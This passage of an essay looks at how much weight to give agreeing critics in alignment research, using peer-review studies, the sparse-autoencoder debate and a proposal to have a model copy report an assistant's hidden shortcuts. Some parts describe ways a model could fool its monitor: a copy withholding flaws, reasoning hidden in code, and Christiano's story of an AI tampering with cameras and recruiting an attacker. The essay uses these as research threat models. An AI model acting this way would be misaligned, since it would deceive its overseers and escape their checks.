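| Each copies the first critic half the time and otherwise judges alone | 20 | 583 | 3.3% |
| Both always copy the first critic | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |

Three independent rejections are therefore much stronger evidence than one rejection that two other critics repeat, though the author sees three rejections in either case.

A critic who copies the first critic half the time will contradict them only after judging alone, so an approval that follows a rejection counts in full. Its ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, and the rejection and approval together raise the chance from 10% to 14%. If a colleague has just heard the senior researcher dismiss the second-reader proposal and likes it anyway, the author should take that more seriously than another rejection.

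### The objection that copying is rarely blind

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that philosophers had dismissed dependent opinions too quickly. Barnett explains the objection in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam. You don't know an answer, so you peek at your neighbors' papers. Anna has written one answer and Beth and Chad have written another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth.

Lackey would ask how Chad came to copy Beth. If he checked her reasoning, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copied her without thinking, he isn't as rational as the other two, and we can ignore him for that reason, without a special rule about dependence. Coady had already argued in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, and that the formal argument for it makes an assumption Goldman wasn't entitled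 to.

Barnett replies that agreement counts only to the extent that nobody could have predicted it. If Chad would have caught some of Beth's mistakes, his agreement is some evidence that she is right, because he might have disagreed. Suppose the forum comment on the second-reader proposal has an 80% chance of being correct, and a colleague checks it in a way that would expose half of all mistaken objections. If the colleague finds nothing wrong, the chance rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If the colleague agrees with whatever they check, the chance stays at 80%.

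On this account, the judgments of people who have never met can be completely dependent on each other. Barnett imagines two ways of telling a chicken's sex, one from its head movements and one from its strut, each right 90% of the time. Dawn uses the head movements and says that a chicken is female. Millions of other people use the strut and say it's male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the chicken is equally likely to be male or female, because the millions have all run the same test. Fifty alignment researchers who reject the second-reader proposal because of a rule of thumb, "never train a model against its own monitor", are in a similar position. The proposal's author needs to work out whether the rule applies here, but only once.

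Lackey seems right about how people usually rely on one another, and Barnett about how to count that reliance. Goldman had also allowed that someone who hears another expert's reasons, checks them for flaws and ends up convinced can add weight. So an author shouldn't ignore a critic merely because that critic spoke second.

### What critics can share

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) separates three reasons why two doctors might give the same diagnosis: they used the same test results, they talked to each other, or they had similar training. The agreement looks the same in each case but deserves different amounts of trust. Dependence can sometimes help, because a second positive result from the same device can reassure you that the device isn't just producing noise. The paper also shows that the standard Bayesian tools can't yet represent even a small network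 of people who all talk to one another. Alignment research is much like such a network, so an author can't hope for exact figures like those in the table above.

*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) distinguishes between experts deciding alone, which is what people often mean by "independent", and experts having different perspectives. Asking ten identical experts who never confer is like checking the same evidence ten times. Experts who do confer can be more reliable than isolated ones, because one may rule out a possibility that another couldn't. Wright also found a hidden, unsupported assumption in a published proof that agreement is more trustworthy when experts decide more independently. The proof assumed that less independent experts agree more often only on false claims.

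For the two groups that criticized the second-reader proposal, the author could look for these links:

| What they may share | How it could happen here | What would reassure the author |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Both assume that a copy of a deceptive model will help it deceive | One group reaches the same conclusion without that assumption |
| Evidence | Both cite the same experiment on one small model | A second experiment on a different model |
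| Methods | Both apply the rule about monitors | One has a proof and the other has data |
| Funders | One funder pays both and prefers a rival approach | The groups have different funders, or one criticizes work that its own funder likes |
| Each other's verdict | The experimenters read the theorists' post before writing theirs | Both wrote down their views before seeing the other's |

Funding can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Five favorable reports from drug companies would therefore be much weaker evidence than five from unconnected nonprofits.

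In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues tested how seeing other people's scores affects evaluators. In two grant competitions at a research university, 369 evaluators scored 97 projects, saw other scores that the experimenters had made higher or lower than their own, and could then revise. Evaluators who saw lower scores lowered their own by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. The explanations from those who saw lower scores also showed that they had looked harder for weaknesses.

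If a panel discusses a proposal and gives it three low scores, some of the weaknesses it found may be real, but two of the reviewers may have lowered their scores to match the third. It's worth asking what each reviewer thought before the discussion. The same complaint from several AI reviewers should also count for less, since Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for human reviewers.

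### Agreeing on the verdict or on the flaw

Two groups of critics are much less likely to pick out the same faulty step by accident than to agree that a proposal is bad. They may both reject it by chance, or because they dislike the same style of work. In Wen's study, experts agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, even though the majority did no better than guessing.

Sometimes the reasons contradict each other. Suppose the theorists say the second copy will notice every hidden shortcut and choose to keep quiet, whereas the experimentalists say it will be too weak to notice them. They can't both be right about the same model, but the two criticisms don't cancel out.

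Suppose two objections contradict each other, and the author gives each a 30% chance of being right and thinks either one would defeat the proposal. Because they can't both be right, the chance that one of them is right is the sum, 60%. If they were compatible and independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Contradictory objections are therefore worse for the proposal than independent ones that are equally plausible.

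The contradiction gives the author reason to lower both 30% figures, because each group has studied the question and rejected the other's account. If each falls to 20%, the total is 40%. The author should also ask whether the two objections cover every possibility. Here, the second copy could still notice the shortcuts and report them honestly, which is what the proposal depends on.

The author can also investigate the contradiction by planting obvious shortcuts in some files and asking the second copy about them when it has no reason to hide anything. If it finds them all, the experimentalists were wrong about that kind of shortcut. With each objection starting at 30%, this result raises the theorists' objection to 30/70, or 43%, but lowers the total risk from 60% to 43%.

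If both groups reject the proposal but neither can defend its reason when asked, something else probably led them to reject it. It might be a well-founded suspicion or just a fashion, and the author can't tell which from their agreement.

### What two committees noticed at NeurIPS

Beygelzimer and colleagues had compared the decisions of the two committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compared the individual points those committees made. Liu and colleagues used a language model to split the reviews and decision notes for 298 papers with public reviews into 25,868 separate claims, then to match claims that made the same point.

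A paper's reviewers, usually seven or eight across the two committees, raised 27 distinct issues on average. Only one reviewer mentioned 81% of them. To estimate how many more issues further reviewers would have raised, Liu and colleagues used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen yet:

total ≈ issues seen + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1))

Here *m* is the number of reviewers, *f*₁ is the number of issues that exactly one of them raised, and *f*₂ the number that exactly two raised. If most issues come up only once, there must be many more that nobody has mentioned. With eight reviewers and 27 issues, of which 22 came up once and three twice, the estimate is 27 + 0.875 × 22 × 21/8, or about 78. The estimate for the median paper in the study was about 90. One reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that such a pool would eventually raise,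 and a committee raises 18%.

An author shouldn't dismiss an objection because only one person made it. Suppose a reviewer mentions a certain flaw 6% of the time when it's there and 1% when it isn't. Another reviewer's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95, so it hardly lowers the probability that the flaw is there.

The other committee matched 34.3% of reviewers' claims at some level of detail and 11.9% exactly. Some of this agreement may come from points that reviewers would make about any paper. To check, Liu and colleagues sorted the claims that could be checked against a paper into categories, then compared pairs of reviews of the same paper with pairs of reviews of different papers. A broad category might cover whether a paper compares its method adequately with earlier ones, and a very narrow one whether it reports results on three particular datasets.

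| Number of categories | Claims that match, same paper | Claims that match, different papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.1% | 12.4% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.2% | 6.1% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 12.3% | 3.2% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.6% | 0.7% | 9 |
| 6,000 | 2.0% | 0.1% | about 20 |

When criticisms are sorted into 50 broad categories, reviews of unrelated papers match more than half as often as reviews of the same paper. Two critics who both complain about "insufficient baselines" may just make that complaint often. With 1,000 narrow categories, matches are about nine times as common between reviews of the same paper as between reviews of unrelated papers. When two critics share a narrow complaint, something about the proposal almost certainly prompted it.

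Agreement between critics doesn't make a complaint right. A language model checked the claims about 101 of the papers against the text. The text clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete claims, and claims that both committees had raised held up no better than the others. One reviewer, for example, was surprised that a paper didn't mention an earlier work that it does discuss. If several readers miss the same passage, it's probably hard to find, which is a problem with the writing rather than the idea.

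The checker was right on 48 of 50 test cases, but it read the final versions of the papers because the submitted versions weren't public. Some authors may have added the missing material after reviewers asked for it, so the true share of mistaken criticisms could be lower than 18.2%. NeurIPS had also accepted all the papers, so the study can't show whether bad papers attract more recurring complaints than good ones. An author would need that comparison to estimate a likelihood ratio.

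Recurring complaints affect decisions. The senior reviewer who wrote up each committee's decision mentioned 5.7% of the issues raised by one reviewer, 27.1% of those raised by two and 56.5% of those raised by three or more. Whether the issue was correct made no difference. An author who wants a paper accepted therefore has to address criticisms that several reviewers share, even when they are mistaken, as well as real flaws.

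### Sparse autoencoders

In alignment research, the best recent example of several critics agreeing is the reaction in 2025 to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for interpretability.

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each word, called an activation. A single number in the list usually responds to several unrelated things, so it's hard to interpret. An SAE is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

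activation ≈ baseline + *f*₁ × direction₁ + *f*₂ × direction₂ + …

Training rewards the SAE for matching the activation closely and penalizes it for using many directions at once, so almost all the weights *f* are zero for any given word. One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model has about 131,000 dictionary entries, of which about 114 are active at a time. Researchers read the texts that activate an entry and label the entry accordingly, for example as "mentions of living rooms".

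Researchers hoped that these entries would correspond to the concepts a model uses. They could then look for the entries involved in deception, for example, and the most optimistic wanted a complete list of everything a model was representing. Early results in 2023 were promising, and many researchers took up the method. But nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check the entries against, so it was hard to tell how well SAEs worked.

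Two studies in 2025 looked for a practical task on which SAEs would beat simpler tools. Both used probes, small classifiers that use an activation to classify text on a yes-or-no question. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation, while an SAE probe uses a few entries from the SAE's dictionary. If those entries are meaningful, the SAE probe should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

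In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods and picking whichever did best on validation data. With plenty of good data, this procedure picked the SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

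The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions. But SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with few examples, imbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. SAEs did help find errors in datasets, but simpler methods could too. The researchers had published an earlier, more hopeful version, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative".

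At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes could detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training) that weren't in the probes' training data. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. A probe that used a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than ordinary probes on the new requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even an ordinary probe did worse when it was given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

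Kantamneni and colleagues mention two other negative results. Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE entries were worse than single neurons at separating facts about geography, and Farrell and colleagues found that SAEs were worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model. Smith and colleagues add a negative result by Wu and colleagues on steering, which means changing a model's behavior by adjusting its activations.

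### How many critics were there?

The five studies covered different tasks, but they aren't fully independent, because many of the same people worked on them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies, Arthur Conmy on the DeepMind and bioweapons studies, and Atticus Geiger on the geography and steering studies. Both probing studies also used SAEs that DeepMind had trained for the same 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. If those SAEs had been unusually bad, they would have distorted the results of both. Kantamneni and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their main tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

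Suppose someone gave SAEs a 30% chance of transforming interpretability, and each negative result had a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Five independent results would lower that chance to about 1%, while two would lower it to about 10%. The right figure is presumably in between, because a good method could fail one test and pass another even when the same person runs both.

DeepMind's researchers had good reason to want SAEs to succeed. They had built and released a large set of them and, as they wrote, put a lot of energy into the method. That makes their disappointing verdict harder to dismiss than one from rivals.

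The critics agreed less about what was wrong. Smith and colleagues couldn't say whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model had no such concept to learn. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which Nanda also worked on, identifies a different problem. A larger SAE may add concepts that a smaller one missed, but it may also learn narrower combinations of concepts, because that lets it use fewer entries at a time. So the size of the dictionary affects which "concepts" researchers find.

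Several researchers also agreed on a more specific flaw, feature absorption. An SAE might have an entry for words that begin with S that fails to activate on one particular S word because a more specific entry activates instead. Identifying this problem allowed people to work on it, and Smith and colleagues thought a new variant called the Matryoshka SAE had made substantial progress. The criticism that SAEs don't help on practical tasks was more important, but it didn't describe a problem anyone could fix directly.

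### DeepMind's decision and the replies

DeepMind's team decided to give basic research on SAEs lower priority. They wrote that their probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own". They were convinced by the combination of several failures on practical tasks, the growing list of flaws, and the shortage of clear successes. They said that if SAEs were such a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where they beat simpler methods.

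They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and planned to work on other things, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. But they didn't say that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring puzzling behavior, and had used them to find misleading patterns in their own data.

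Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the probing tests measured the wrong thing. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understood, a probe that used only a few of those concepts might not generalize any better than an ordinary one. Marks thought a fairer test was to have a person read the concepts' labels and remove the irrelevant concepts. He had done this in his own work to stop a classifier from relying on gender. But he acknowledged that someone had since found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which made his result less impressive than it had seemed.

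One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing result was only one factor, but that detecting harmful intent mattered in practice. Slightly worse performance from SAEs would have been fine, the researcher said, but such a large gap suggested they weren't finding the right concepts. Marks accepted several of the other reasons. He agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's thinking probably had to change their mind a lot. He hadn't been counting on one, because he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough versions should already be useful.

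A commenter also argued that the comparison was unfair because the test started from a human definition of harmful intent, and an ordinary probe is close to the ideal tool for finding something you have already defined. If the model has a slightly different concept of its own, the SAE might find that one and score badly. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's behavior, such as refusing a request.

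These replies successfully defend SAEs as a way to discover things you weren't looking for. They give much less support to the claim that SAEs would soon make models easy to understand, which was the main subject of DeepMind's post. Researchers using SAEs to generate hypotheses had little reason to change plans in 2025, but those planning to spend two years making SAEs slightly more accurate, expecting practical uses to follow, had good reason to reconsider.

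Some people argued for SAEs by pointing to how many researchers worked on them. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an outsider estimated that half of the research on the inner workings of models was about SAEs, and thought it unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken. But many of them had joined because the same early papers excited them, so their work didn't represent hundreds of separate judgements that SAEs work. The five negative results weren't separate judgements either, for much the same reason.

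Researchers were still developing SAEs and studying their faults in late 2026. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), from June, introduces a variant that reproduces activations more accurately. The variant scored 93.71% on eight probing tasks, compared with 93.69% for the SAE it started from, and the paper does not claim that it is easier to interpret. Kantamneni's group had similarly noticed in 2025 that more accurate reconstruction didn't seem to make SAEs more useful.

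*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) compares SAE probes with probes on the whole activation and probes on randomly chosen SAE entries. So at least some of the people who still work on SAEs seem to have accepted the critics' demand for strong comparisons.

### A survey of 53 specialists

An author might hope to find out what the whole field thinks. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. Participants scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance (how much a solution would reduce the risk of severe harm) and for tractability (whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress).

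All but one of the 53 specialists rated at least one area 4 or higher on both measures. But they gave only 546 assessments, or about five per area, because O'Brien and colleagues encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, and all three gave it a 5. If individual ratings typically differ from the true average by a point, an average of three ratings will typically be off by about 0.6. The fifth-ranked area scored 4.5 for importance, so a few more replies could easily change the order.

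The specialists rated interpretability work on how models reason and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as very important, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in either area in two years. The survey closed in March 2025, just as the negative results on SAEs were coming out. Marks and the DeepMind team could probably both have accepted those ratings, since they mostly disagreed about what the existing tools could do, not about whether understanding models would be valuable.

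The survey's results differ much more sharply from the views of the critics in the previous section. Six of its top ten areas are about better tests for dangerous abilities, and practical work generally ranked higher than theory. Soares and Wentworth thought that most of the field's practical work avoided the main problem. The difference is partly due to the questions being asked. The survey counted any harm that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion, whereas Soares and Wentworth were asking what would keep AI systems under control once they are far more capable than people.

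The second-reader proposal would probably belong to oversight and monitoring of AI agents, the area that came fourth. Nine specialists rated this area, more than rated any other in the top five, and gave it an average of 4.67 for importance. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to work on monitoring, but nobody asked the nine whether a copy of a model would report what the model hides.

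## How to find the reasons behind a vague reaction

The author can't learn from surveys why the senior researcher shrugged at the second-reader proposal, but the senior researcher might be able to explain. Asking "Why?" tends to get another vague answer. More specific questions are easier to answer, and they help the author tell whether the critic has a good objection, has misunderstood the proposal, wants something different from it, or has nothing particular in mind.

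| Question | What the answer can reveal | A possible answer about the second-reader proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What is the first step you expect to fail? | An objection, or a misunderstanding if the proposal has no such step | "Nobody will have time to read all those lists" (the training only needs their length) |
| What result in three months would surprise you? | Whether the critic doubts anything that an experiment could show | "None. I expect it to work on today's models" |
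| Which similar proposal do you rate higher, and why? | Which part of the proposal the critic dislikes | "The same thing with a different model as the reader" |
| Is it worthless or merely insufficient? | Whether the critic has a different goal | "It's fine for careless work, but it won't stop a model that wants to deceive you" |

The last question would have saved Shimi some trouble in 2021, when it took a long comment thread to establish that Yudkowsky's "pointless" probably meant something closer to "insufficient". If a critic can't answer any of the questions, their vague reaction still counts for only a little.

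### Turning the shrug into a test

Suppose the author emails the senior researcher to ask which step would fail first. The reply is "The checking. It's the same model."

That could mean the copy won't detect the shortcuts, will detect them but withhold them, or will classify them as not worth listing. The author asks which of these the senior researcher means. The senior researcher once had a model grade its own summaries, and it repeatedly failed to mark down the kinds of mistakes it made itself. When asked for a better proposal, the senior researcher suggests the same training with another developer's model as the reader.

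So the complaint is about the choice of reader and is separate from the forum commenter's worry about training on the lists. The author can now also test the claim that a copy misses many of the original's shortcuts because both models treat them as acceptable.

To test it, the author takes fifty pieces of the assistant's work from before any training and marks the shortcuts by hand. A trained assistant may have learned to hide things from the copy in particular, which would make the two objections hard to tell apart. The copy and a different model of similar ability then each list the shortcuts they find.

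Before seeing any results, the senior researcher gives an 80% chance that the copy will list fewer than half of the shortcuts, and the author gives 30%. If it does list fewer than half, that result was 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely on the senior researcher's view as on the author's. An author who had thought the two views equally plausible should then give the senior researcher's view a probability of about 73%. If the copy lists at least half, the ratio is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, in the author's favor, and the probability of the author's view rises to about 78%.

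Using the other reader tests the senior researcher's explanation. If that reader misses as many shortcuts as the copy does, the senior researcher made a good prediction for the wrong reason, and switching readers won't help.

### Hebbar's exercise

Vivek Hebbar, an alignment researcher, set a longer exercise that a critic can do alone:

1. Pick a proposal and a specific task for the AI, and describe the training in as much concrete detail as possible.
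2. Go through Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, and pick the two or three that matter most for this proposal.
3. Decide how promising the proposal is overall. A proposal that fails as written but looks fixable counts as promising.
4. If it isn't promising, name the most fatal and unfixable issue. If there are several, look for a deeper source that they share.
5. Describe the broadest class of proposals that these issues rule out.

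Asking for an *unfixable* issue keeps the critic from rejecting a proposal over something its author could repair in a week. Asking for the broadest class of methods with that issue helps because critics rarely volunteer how widely an objection applies. For the senior researcher, the class would be methods in which a copy of a model checks that model's work. The author can avoid the objection by having something other than a copy do the checking and keeping the rest of the proposal.

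One published answer shows how the exercise can go wrong. It examined a proposal to have an AI reason in plain English so that people can check its reasoning for deceptive plans. The respondent named seven fatal issues and indicated there were more. One was that people would trust the written reasoning without solid grounds for thinking it showed the AI's real thoughts.

That is a good, specific objection, and the respondent's notes described some ways to test it. Researchers can have a second model paraphrase the reasoning to see whether performance drops because the original wording contained a hidden code. They can also edit or delete the reasoning and see whether the AI's conclusions change.

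But the respondent then traced all the issues to a deeper one, that nothing in the approach aimed the training at the small set of possible AIs that would be safe. This objection applied to every proposal without an explicit reason to expect exactly such an AI, which the respondent thought included every specific training proposal they knew of. The criticism was then general again and applied equally to almost any other proposal. One commenter found several of the claims wrong, underdefined or very overconfident. The respondent had openly described the text as mostly a dump of intuitions.

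An author who receives an answer like this can learn more from the seven issues than from the deeper source. The claim about the deeper source may be right, but it needs its own argument.

### Christiano's failure stories

Often no experiment is possible, because the critic is worried about AI systems that don't exist yet. The author can ask the critic to describe, step by step, how the proposal would lead to disaster. Paul Christiano has used this as a research method. He thinks of a training method, looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction, and tries to design a method that avoids that failure.

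In one of his examples, an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. The story goes like this:

- The AI comes to understand the world better than the people rating its plans.
- Some plans gain influence in ways that people can't see in the videos.
- The AI can use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a convincing fiction.
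- The fiction looks better than anything that could really happen, so the AI picks one of those plans.

Christiano then adds detail to the story. Perhaps the AI changes some configuration files in a way that creates a security hole, and sends an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. Adding detail can expose a mistake. In another of his stories, an AI predicted everything by simulating the world atom by atom. He realised this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. The story still worked with a less detailed simulation, so he kept the objection in a more accurate form.

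Rohin Shah liked the method but wasn't sure he could use it himself. He thought one could always object that nobody can fully control what an AI learns, so it will do something terrible in some situation its designers didn't consider. Christiano said he basically starts with that objection. He then tries to say what the AI has learned, what the situation is, and why the combination leads to disaster. He agreed that it takes judgement to decide when a story is detailed enough.

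A critic of the second-reader proposal might say that the copy gets less careful towards the end of a long job, so the assistant learns to put its shortcuts in the last few files. The lists would then get shorter, the company would stop checking the work by hand, and a serious fault would reach customers. The author can test the first step now by checking whether the copy misses more in the last files than in the first.

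Christiano wants a method that works in the worst case, so he rejects a method if he can tell one plausible story of how it fails. He put the chance of finding a method with no such story at 25–50%, and he didn't know whether or when the camera story would come true. Most researchers claim much less for their proposals than worst-case success. If critics could tell the same failure story about nearly any method, it is weak evidence against a particular proposal, so the critic also has to say how likely the story is.

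### When people invent their reasons

A critic may sincerely give a clear reason that has little to do with the original reaction. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

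Another of their experiments is closer to research criticism. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the warm version mostly found his accent attractive, and those who saw the cold version mostly found it irritating. The second group's dislike of him had made the accent irritating, but they believed that the accent had made them like him less. A critic who dislikes the group behind a proposal could make the same mistake and sincerely blame the proposal's choice of reader.

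Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain a judgement, they often just pick a cause that seems plausible. They accepted that some participants may have been right that something mattered more than the factor being tested. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that their stockings study doesn't discredit introspection, because researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding.

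Newer evidence also suggests that people often know how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between movies, that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. These reports correlated with the weights that best explained their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for movies. The participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices.

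This suggests that critics will explain their reactions better after comparing several proposals on the same points than after responding casually to one. Their choices may still be wrong, since someone can know exactly why they prefer a weak proposal.

An author can check a specific objection even if the critic made it up on the spot. Whether it was the critic's real reason matters more if the objection turns out to be wrong. It's then worth asking whether the critic likes the proposal any better. If not, the critic had another reason for the verdict, and refuting the stated one hasn't dealt with it.

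### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams, and asked some of them to analyze why they felt as they did. The ratings of students who hadn't analyzed their reasons correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for those who had. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Analyzing reasons again moved choices away from expert opinion, and so did evaluating every attribute of every course.

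The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives several reasons not to rely too heavily on the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have mixed them up. In an early version, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it and agreed more with the experts, but five students are too few to show much. Students may also lack the words for what they taste, which is less of a problem for a researcher who discusses experiments for a living.

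As a simple precaution, the author can ask the critic for a rating first and reasons afterwards. Olah's exercise of comparing ratings with a mentor already collects the numbers separately. If the critic's rating changes during the explanation, the author at least knows both numbers.

A prediction with a date helps more, because the senior researcher's 80% can be scored whether or not the story about the summaries was the real reason for it. After a dozen such predictions, the author would have some idea how much to trust this critic's hunches. It's still best to ask for the probability before the explanation. But predictions don't help much with the most important disagreements in alignment, which are often about events that nobody can score within a few months.

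### An AI system that asked reviewers to be clearer

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomized trial of asking critics to explain themselves. The researchers divided the papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of each paper's reviews were eligible for feedback.

About an hour after a reviewer posted an eligible review, an AI system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system then sent the reviewer private suggestions, usually three or four. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and the authors never saw them.

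Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The system made no suggestions on some eligible reviews, mostly because they were already clear. If we include those, reviewers revised at least 22% of eligible reviews, so the suggestions still had a large effect.

| Outcome | Control | Eligible for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in a review's length | 7 words | 21 words |
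| Average length of authors' rebuttals | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% (not a significant difference) |

Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked those cases from reviewers who had used most of the suggestions, and reviewers overall used only 17.7% of the suggestions. The average change in scores also didn't differ significantly between the groups.

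So the prompting made criticism clearer without making it noticeably kinder or harsher. Reviewers may have had reasons all along and not written them down, or they may have kept their verdicts and found some reasons to support them. The result fits both explanations equally well.

One of the examples shows helpful clarification, and another is more suspicious. In the first, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama models. The system pointed out that the paper reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 and a particular dataset. In the second, a reviewer complained that a paper tested only image classification. The system suggested two questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word, so the comment became more specific but the new part came from the AI system.

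A busy critic may also just agree if the author asks by email, "Is it that the copy shares the assistant's blind spots?", so it's better to start with an open question.

### Learning from authors' replies

*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent decline in the quality of the typical review at major AI conferences, despite widespread complaints. To assess how useful reviews are to authors, it measured, among other things, whether they suggest concrete steps and whether they refer to particular parts of the paper. It helps to keep these two measures separate, because a reviewer could suggest a concrete step, such as "Test three more models", without reading the paper.

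In *RBTACT*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used authors' rebuttals to learn which review comments lead to changes. They matched 75,542 comments from ICLR 2024 reviews to the passages that answered them, then ranked the answers. Revisions already made ranked highest, followed by specific plans, vague promises, defences without any change, and attempts to deflect the comment.

They then built about 22,000 pairs of comments on the same aspect of the same paper, in which one comment had led to more revision than the other. They used these pairs to train a small language model to write comments like the more successful ones. Human experts rated the model's comments 3.46 out of 5 for how easily authors could act on them, higher than comments from the much larger models in the comparison. The more successful comments in the training pairs were barely longer than the others, so length doesn't explain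 their success.

However, authors want reviewers to raise their scores, and they revise most readily when the change is easy. A request for a clearer figure will nearly always succeed. The forum comment about the second-reader proposal might get a long defence and no revision, because answering it properly could mean redesigning the training. This kind of data is good for learning how to phrase a criticism, but it could mislead anyone who used it to decide which criticisms matter.

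### When to ask

Explaining reactions to thirty ideas a month, at ten minutes each, takes a senior researcher five hours, so authors have to be selective about when they ask for an explanation. If there's a one in ten chance that the answer reveals a flaw the author would otherwise discover only after 40 days of work, asking saves four days on average. If the author could test the whole idea in an afternoon, asking would save about 25 minutes, and running the test would be more considerate.

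Asking a critic to explain a vague reaction makes most sense when the critic has worked on something similar and the author is about to commit weeks or months. It makes less sense when the critic dismisses nearly everything, unless the author wants to know which few proposals the critic likes. AI reviewers and colleagues can find many of the obvious problems before the author asks the critic.

One question is usually enough to start with. In the ICLR trial, reviewers who received fewer suggestions used a larger share of them, although Thakkar and colleagues didn't assign the number of suggestions at random. A good default question is which step would fail first. If someone dismisses the whole field, "worthless or merely insufficient?" is a better question.

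If the critic answers, the author can write the objection down in a sentence or two and send it back for correction. This takes the critic a minute and catches misunderstandings on both sides. It's also worth telling the critic how the test came out, since critics rarely get that feedback.

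## When a lower opinion should change the plan

Suppose a researcher hears a good objection to their second-reader proposal and now gives it a 5% chance of working instead of 10%. The proposal will probably fail by either estimate, and whether to keep working on it is a separate question.

### Working on an idea you don't expect to succeed

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought scientists should accept whichever approach has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue one that has solved far fewer if it is solving them faster than its rivals. Galileo's physics at first explained much less than Aristotle's, but it was improving quickly.

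An author can therefore spend a year on the second-reader proposal without telling anyone to rely on it. Laudan's criterion helps less at the start, because a month-old idea has too short a record to show a rate of progress. It also favors ideas that make quick progress on easy problems. Wentworth complained about this tendency in the field when he compared it to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight.

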